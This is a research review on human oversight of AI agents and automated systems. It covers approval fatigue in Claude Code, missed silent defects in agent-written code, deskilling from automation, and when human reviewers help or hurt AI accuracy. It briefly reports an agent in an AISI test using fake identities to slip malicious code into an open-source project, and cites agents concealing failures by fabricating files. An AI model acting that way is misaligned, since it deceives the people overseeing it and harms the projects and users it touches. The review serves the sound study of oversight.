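The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety systems did not flag. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then be harmful, even though the share of flagged sessions with harm was much lower in auto mode. Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode to rule this out.

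The experiment is better evidence that people miss dangerous commands, while the flagged sessions show that serious harm can still occur under manual approval. Both come from the company that sells auto mode, and neither shows how much safer it is in ordinary work.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. This is compatible with the experiment if people are more attentive when examining one important change than when answering a fiftieth routine prompt. People do sometimes stop serious attacks. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent used fake identities to try to add malicious code to an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. However, AISI's *Incident Report* warns that several of the agents' attempts were only narrowly stopped, and that stopping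 them depended on human vigilance.

### Defects that pass the tests

A silent defect in the finished code is harder to find than a dangerous command visible in the prompt, because the program runs and the tests pass.

AI-written checks do not necessarily help people catch errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to assess AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

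*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether people working with an agent find silent defects, meaning defects that automatic checks do not detect. Thirty-six participants with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made the checks fail in two others, and contained a silent defect in the remaining two. The instructions explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

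One task was to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

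| Stage | Number of the 71 attempts |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. Complete neglect was rare. More often, participants ran a check that could not have found the problem, or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

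Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would learn little about whether the code is right by asking a programmer how sure they are.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference does not prove that slower review finds more defects.

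After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the right risk, and they recognised more of the defects. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice could also have helped. Programmers at work seldom get such prompt feedback on what they missed.

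These were short exercises with planted defects, and participants had less reason to care than they would at work. The result also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another, so a different set of tasks could have produced a very different average.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues examined how long people stay suspicious after a failed check. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between.

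This would be consistent with people briefly paying more attention, until the agent does something right. The evidence is thin, though, because the second group had only six people. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they describe it as suggestive.

Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects they met before any visible failure in the same round. If a visible failure had only raised their attention for a while, the rate should then have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Either a correct answer after a failure makes people less careful than they were at the start, or the 9% is unusually low by chance. Across all silent defects, the detection rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

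### Do experienced users supervise better?

Experienced Claude Code users delegate more than new ones but also interrupt more often. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, the share of sessions with no manual approval rose from about 20% among newer users to more than 40% after 750 sessions. Newer users interrupted 5% of the agent's stretches of work, while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

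Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch and step in when something needs correcting. This could improve oversight if it saves their attention for when it is most needed.

Other explanations fit the same data. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so every new user began by approving each step, and some later changed the setting. People who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which require more human input. The most experienced group is also unusual, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and someone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 was averaging about five a day.

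More interruptions do not mean that users caught more errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic does not count those separately.

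Research on individual programmers gives little reason to assume that experience with agents is enough for catching their errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents had no detectable relationship with finding silent defects, but skill in Python had one. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

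Wu and colleagues found no sign that programmers who give agents more freedom make up for it by being more careful in other ways. These programmers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely than others to use safeguards such as restricted access. Programmers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

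These answers are self-reports, and programmers who no longer read every prompt may still be watching the agent in other ways. Researchers would have to plant the same errors in the sessions of new and experienced users, and count how many each group caught, to find out whether watching works better than approving. Anthropic's usage data are not enough to determine this, because they record when users stepped in but not which errors users missed.

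## Does supervising AI erode the skill that supervision needs?

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the participants who knew Python best fixed the most silent defects. If people lose such knowledge, or never gain it, because AI does the work, they will catch fewer of an AI system's errors even if the system stays the same.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument has five steps:

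1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which is mostly routine. The operator keeps the rest, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting.
3. Operators get this skill from routine work. Without practice their control becomes clumsier, and they find it harder to recall what they know about the plant.
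4. An expert who has only watched for a long time may therefore have become a beginner again.
5. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Many operators in the early 1980s had run their plants by hand before automation arrived. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on these operators' skills, which later operators would never acquire. Supervising coding agents may likewise depend on skills that programmers learned before the agents existed and that later programmers will not acquire.

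The "final irony" in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. When a plant almost never fails, its operators don't get the daily practice that frequent alarms would give them.

### Attention, awareness and skill

An engineer who misses an agent's mistake may have stopped paying attention, lost track of what the agent was doing, or forgotten how to recognise that kind of mistake. These problems develop at different speeds and need different remedies:

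| What fades | How quickly | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Within about half an hour of uneventful watching | A break, or an alarm |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | As soon as the person stops following the work | Time to catch up |
| Skill | Over months without practice | Practice or retraining |

The oldest experimental evidence is about **attention**. Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. She concluded that alarms must do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. For AI agents, the closest evidence is the approval fatigue in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused fewer dangerous commands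 later in a session.

Awareness of what a system is doing takes time to build. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly must act without that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who used coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple problems. That research does not establish how often this happens or how long developers need to catch up.

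Skill loss is best documented among pilots. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites simulator research from 2014 in which airline pilots who relied on automation retained more of their ability to control the aircraft than of the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a stronger predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. Neither finding proves that automation caused a decline, since pilots who are good at flying by hand may also choose to do it more often. But a 1998 review also found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones, which is a concern for overseers of AI because their work is almost entirely cognitive.

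### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studies four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

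The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the change. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.

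The results with AI switched on add to this doubt. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived. If the software helps at all, these patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have been searching less well even with its help, or the difference may be due to chance.

A further criticism reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that two other measures did not fall significantly, is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This fall was proportionally about as large as the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but they were so rare that the data cannot rule out a fall of nearly half.

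Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. A lapse in attention or effort seems more likely than experts forgetting how to recognise an adenoma within three months.

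A Norwegian study tested whether the effect lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
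|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian ones had stopped. The Norwegian study was not randomised either. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the inexperienced ones may have improved by doing more examinations. The two results are also less contradictory than they appear, because the uncertainty in the Norwegian data would still allow experienced doctors' rate to have fallen to about 23%.

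### Experiments on learning with AI

Randomised experiments can rule out changes in patients or workload as explanations, but most of them test learners, and few last longer than a day. They provide more evidence about whether people acquire a skill than about whether experts lose one.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

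The result matters for oversight because programmers need debugging skills to check an agent's work. But these programmers failed to learn something new, which is different from forgetting something they knew. They also used a chat assistant, and a coding agent would have left them even less to do.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after sessions of about 15 minutes with an AI assistant. Participants worked on fraction problems with or without AI, then tried three more unaided. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%. The researchers had excluded people who did badly on the earlier problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. A second experiment fixed this flaw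 by testing participants beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%.

The experiment is better evidence of lost practice and effort than of lost skill. Participants received the same payment whether or not their answers were right, so some may have stopped trying once the help was removed. Fifteen minutes is also too short for adults to forget fractions.

Longer studies give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a 2025 trial with about a thousand secondary-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% with no detectable loss on the exam. In another 2025 experiment, students who had used a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45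 days later. But in a 2026 trial with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.

There is less evidence about people at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Yao also cites a call centre where workers with an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they had it. This comparison was not randomised, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that help from AI makes people worse at their work.

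One explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they still do the thinking. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, and those who wanted to learn may have been more likely to ask for hints. The school trial is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned students to hints or answers.

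### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more of the work, people have fewer chances to look for evidence, question assumptions and practise the task. Their attention, awareness and skill then decline, and they approve more of what they should refuse. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents could learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to accept, which would weaken oversight further.

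The evidence from their paper and from the studies described so far is uneven:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Experiments on watching displays |
| Overseers lose track of the work | Accounts from developers | Observations of plant operators |
| Skill declines over months | None | Pilots, and possibly endoscopists |
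| Less skilled overseers miss more errors | Weaker Python programmers fixed fewer silent defects | Wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists more often |
| Careless approvals make agents harder to oversee | None | A plausible argument from how developers train models |

The argument therefore relies entirely on evidence from other fields for the step that would make the damage lasting, a decline in skill over months. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files, but this does not show that the agents learned to do so from tired reviewers.

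The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" also goes further than the evidence, because most of these studies concern people who handed over a task, not people who carefully checked the result. Checking can be practice, though not for an overseer who clicks "approve" without reading. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86% on the quiz, well above the average for people working without AI. Only a few people worked this way, and they chose to, so the result is at most suggestive.

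Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and requires the person to follow a long plan as it unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but only studies that follow overseers for months can show whether people adapt. The method for such studies is also unsettled. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) points out that people gain experience and cases change over time, and either change can look like an effect of AI on skill.

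### When a skill can safely lapse

People have long let skills lapse when machines made them unnecessary, and maintaining every skill would be expensive. Gan and Gan use a model to show why an organisation might sensibly let its reviewers' skill decline. In their example, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It has little reason to pay for practice, so its staff catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker keeps its staff in practice, and it catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails.

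If those rates stayed constant, the organisation with the better checker would catch more errors overall unless the checker was down more than about 19% of the time. Letting the skill lapse can therefore reduce the average number of missed errors while making an outage far more dangerous. These figures are hypothetical.

For a lapse to be safe, several things must be true:

- The machine is reliable on the deployer's own cases, including unusual ones, or something other than the fading skill catches its errors.
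- The work can stop or wait when the machine is unavailable. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight cannot shut down.
- Failures are obvious. An automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until nobody can control it.
- Someone can relearn the skill, or bring it in from elsewhere, before much harm occurs.

An online shop whose staff forget how to enter refunds by hand meets these conditions, because customers can wait a day while someone looks up the procedure. The shop does not meet them if its staff forget how to judge whether a refund is justified, because it relies on staff to audit the agent's decisions. An endoscopist who can no longer spot adenomas also fails the first condition, because nobody else is looking for the ones the software misses.

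Retraining takes time, so the organisation needs some skill in reserve. Suppose new training takes effect in the fourth month and staff lose 10% of their ability each month. To stay at or above the required level through the third month, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times that level. Gan and Gan conclude that promising to retrain people after a failure is no substitute for having people who can already do the work.

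### Practice, simulation and rotation

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Some industries now require recent practice. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. The studies of pilots suggest that recent practice helps, but they do not establish that these amounts are enough.

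A recommendation to practise can also have little effect if nobody checks whether people follow it. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that deployers rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They report no test of either measure with AI agents. The Polish centres did something much like this rotation, using AI on some days and not on others, and their doctors' unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Rotation may preserve skill without ensuring that people concentrate as hard on days without AI.

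The evidence for simulation is better, though it doesn't come from AI oversight. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 study of medical education in which simulators combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. For overseers of coding agents, a simulation could be a set of recorded runs with known faults that they diagnose without AI help.

Bainbridge noted that a simple simulator is enough to teach operators how a process normally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she advised teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

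## Does adding a human reviewer improve the result?

Practice and simulators cost money, and a deployer has reason to pay for them only if reviewers improve the final result. Reviewers may not improve it, because a reviewer who can correct an AI system's errors can also replace its right answers with wrong ones.

### The break-even condition

Three quantities determine what a reviewer does to accuracy:

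- r is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- h is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer fixes.
- f is the share of the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils.

Review raises accuracy only when the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil, the same rule that Vasudev and colleagues used for interventions in an agent's run:

h × r > f × (1 − r)

Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a human reviewer fixes 40% of its errors but spoils 5% of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes 40 errors but introduces 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. This happens even though the reviewer is eight times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because the system gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

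The quantities h and f resemble the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but they count final answers. Noticing an error doesn't count toward h unless the reviewer also corrects it, and a correct output that the reviewer questions counts toward f only if the reviewer changes it to a wrong one.

The condition becomes stricter as the AI improves. For a reviewer who fixes 40% of errors:

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors fixed | Largest f that does no harm |
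|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

Upgrading the AI while keeping the same reviewer can therefore make useful review harmful. The table assumes that h stays the same, but Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is usually right. If so, h could fall as the AI becomes more accurate, and the combined result could get worse. Reviewers who make less effort may also change fewer correct answers, so f could fall too.

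Accuracy is the wrong measure when some errors cost more than others. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose that each error the reviewer fixes is a missed bleed that would have cost $5,000, and each error they introduce is a needless $100 follow-up on a clear scan. Review then saves $200,000 and wastes $4,500, before the cost of the reviewer's time, even though accuracy falls. With the costs reversed, it would save $4,000 and waste $225,000.

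### What the experiments have found

To find out whether people and AI do better together, researchers need to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured all three, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

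People did better with AI than without it (Hedges' g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The average hides a large difference. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this with the same screen design and an equally accurate AI:

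| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so the break-even condition was equally strict. With human review, accuracy rose 17 percentage points on the bird task, where people corrected more errors than they introduced, but fell 4 points on hotel reviews, where they overturned too many correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

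These results average very different experiments, about 85% of which concerned choices between fixed options. Tasks such as writing or making images had a positive average (g = 0.19), but there were few of them and the gain could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, made the same comparisons for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

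Few researchers had tested the AI alone, so the −0.35 estimate comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the models were probably older than those now in use. Combinations tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

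Part of the poor performance may come from how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session and never found out the right answers. Only 10 papers included a condition in which participants found them out.

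With such feedback, the combination was slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. It is plausible that feedback helps, since people cannot learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. But many reviewers in real workplaces don't get this feedback. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns what that person would have done if released.

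### Why differing errors matter more than average skill

Suppose again that an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Anna, working alone, gets 80 wrong, all of them among the AI's 100. Ben, working alone, gets 200 wrong, but only 20 of them are among the AI's 100. If each of them always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's, Anna would raise accuracy from 90% to 92% and Ben would raise it to 98%. Ben could therefore improve accuracy four times as much as Anna, even though he is much less accurate on his own.

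Ben could also do more damage, because in 180 cases he is wrong and the AI is right. If he always insisted on his own answer, accuracy would fall to 80%. A reviewer can improve the result only in cases where the AI is wrong and the reviewer is right. How much of that possible improvement the reviewer achieves depends on how well they can tell who is right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove this formally. For each case, they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. The final answers beat the AI's only if the cases where the AI was wrong and the final answer was right outnumber the reverse, which is the break-even condition again. Synergy also requires the final answers to beat the person's first answers.

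If the reviewer always keeps an answer they share with the AI, only disagreements matter. Synergy then occurs exactly when the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements where they overrule the AI, and their initial answer was wrong in more than half of those where they defer to it.

They applied these conditions to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. Their counts are enough to calculate h and f:

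| Study | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Together | Errors fixed (h) | Right answers spoiled (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 80% | 42% | 5% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 81% | 78% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
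| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy | 83% | 73% | 78% | 49% | 16% |

The AI was equally accurate in the knee and colitis studies, and clinicians corrected a similar share of its errors in both. The final result was 3 points worse than the AI's in the knee study and 4 points better in the colitis study, because the knee specialists changed twice as large a share of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

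In the four studies where review lowered accuracy, the AI was better than the clinicians, who seem to have lost accuracy mostly by relying on it too little. When the AI was right and a clinician's first answer was wrong, the clinician kept the wrong answer 66% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the clinician's first answer was right, the clinician gave up the right answer only 14% of the time. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, call the drop in accuracy a "dominance trap" and suggest instead that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

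Having to answer first may have made them stick to their answers. All four studies also used simulated AI advice, while two of the three successful studies used advice from a real system. One of those two, the spinal study, used only 12 images.

### Two biases among radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT experiment on how specialists combine their own judgment with an AI's. The researchers had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

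The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information of their own, but did not combine it well with the AI's estimates.

The zero average came from two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. More information should not make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the researchers estimated how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

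new log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log-odds)

Writing a probability as log-odds lets one add independent pieces of evidence. An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists differed from this ideal in two ways.

**Automation neglect** means giving the AI too little weight, the reverse of automation bias. The estimated weight on the AI, b, was 0.26, compared with 0.88 on the radiologists' own view. This mistake alone would lose some of the AI's benefit but would not make anyone less accurate, because a radiologist who adjusts their assessment too little in the right direction is still more accurate than one who doesn't adjust it at all.

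**Signal dependence neglect** means treating the AI's estimate as an independent second opinion when it is based on the same image. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the chance at 40%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 40%. Two independent estimates of 40% would together justify 64%, but the AI's estimate adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. In 22.5% of readings, this mistake moved the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's estimate made them less accurate.

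Given these biases, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. Even if missing a condition were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half the cases, mostly without the AI. The calculation covers one condition at a time and applies to software that gives a probability, so a chatbot that gives reasons might lead to different mistakes.

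The reasons for ignoring good advice also vary between jobs. In an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*), Moehring described a separate experiment with fact-checkers. When the AI's confidence score was very high, fact-checkers who saw it did worse than the AI alone, and some overrode the AI even when it rated a statement 95% likely to be true. The main cause was overconfidence in their own knowledge.

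### Overrides by judges, hiring managers and child-welfare staff

American bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with an algorithm's prediction of who will miss court or be arrested again. As when someone intervenes in an agent's run, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' decisions to release or detain defendants in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reached judges more or less at random. They used the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released the defendants they detained. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look worse just for releasing more people.

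On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified the good judges by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. A few judges used it to find real exceptions to the algorithm's predictions, but most saw exceptions where there were none. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested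 for a serious violent offence while on release.

Incentives affect overrides too. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if they could point to the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

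Judges' reliance on algorithms also varies with place and time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites research on Virginia judges who changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores but later relied on them less. A court that measured the effect of the scores only in the first year could therefore misjudge their effect in later years.

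*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work. Managers who appeared to overrule the test's recommendations more often than others with similar applicants ended up with worse hires on average. The managers may have known things about applicants that the test did not measure, but this did not make up for their mistakes.

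Recruiters who work with newer AI may also have less control than they think. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals, who believed they had the final say even though generative AI shaped the information they used to evaluate candidates. If the AI's summary leaves out a good applicant's strengths, the recruiter can't see what is missing, so human reviewers catch almost none of these errors. People also miss bias that is visible. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which 528 participants screened invented applicants and followed biased advice 90% of the time.

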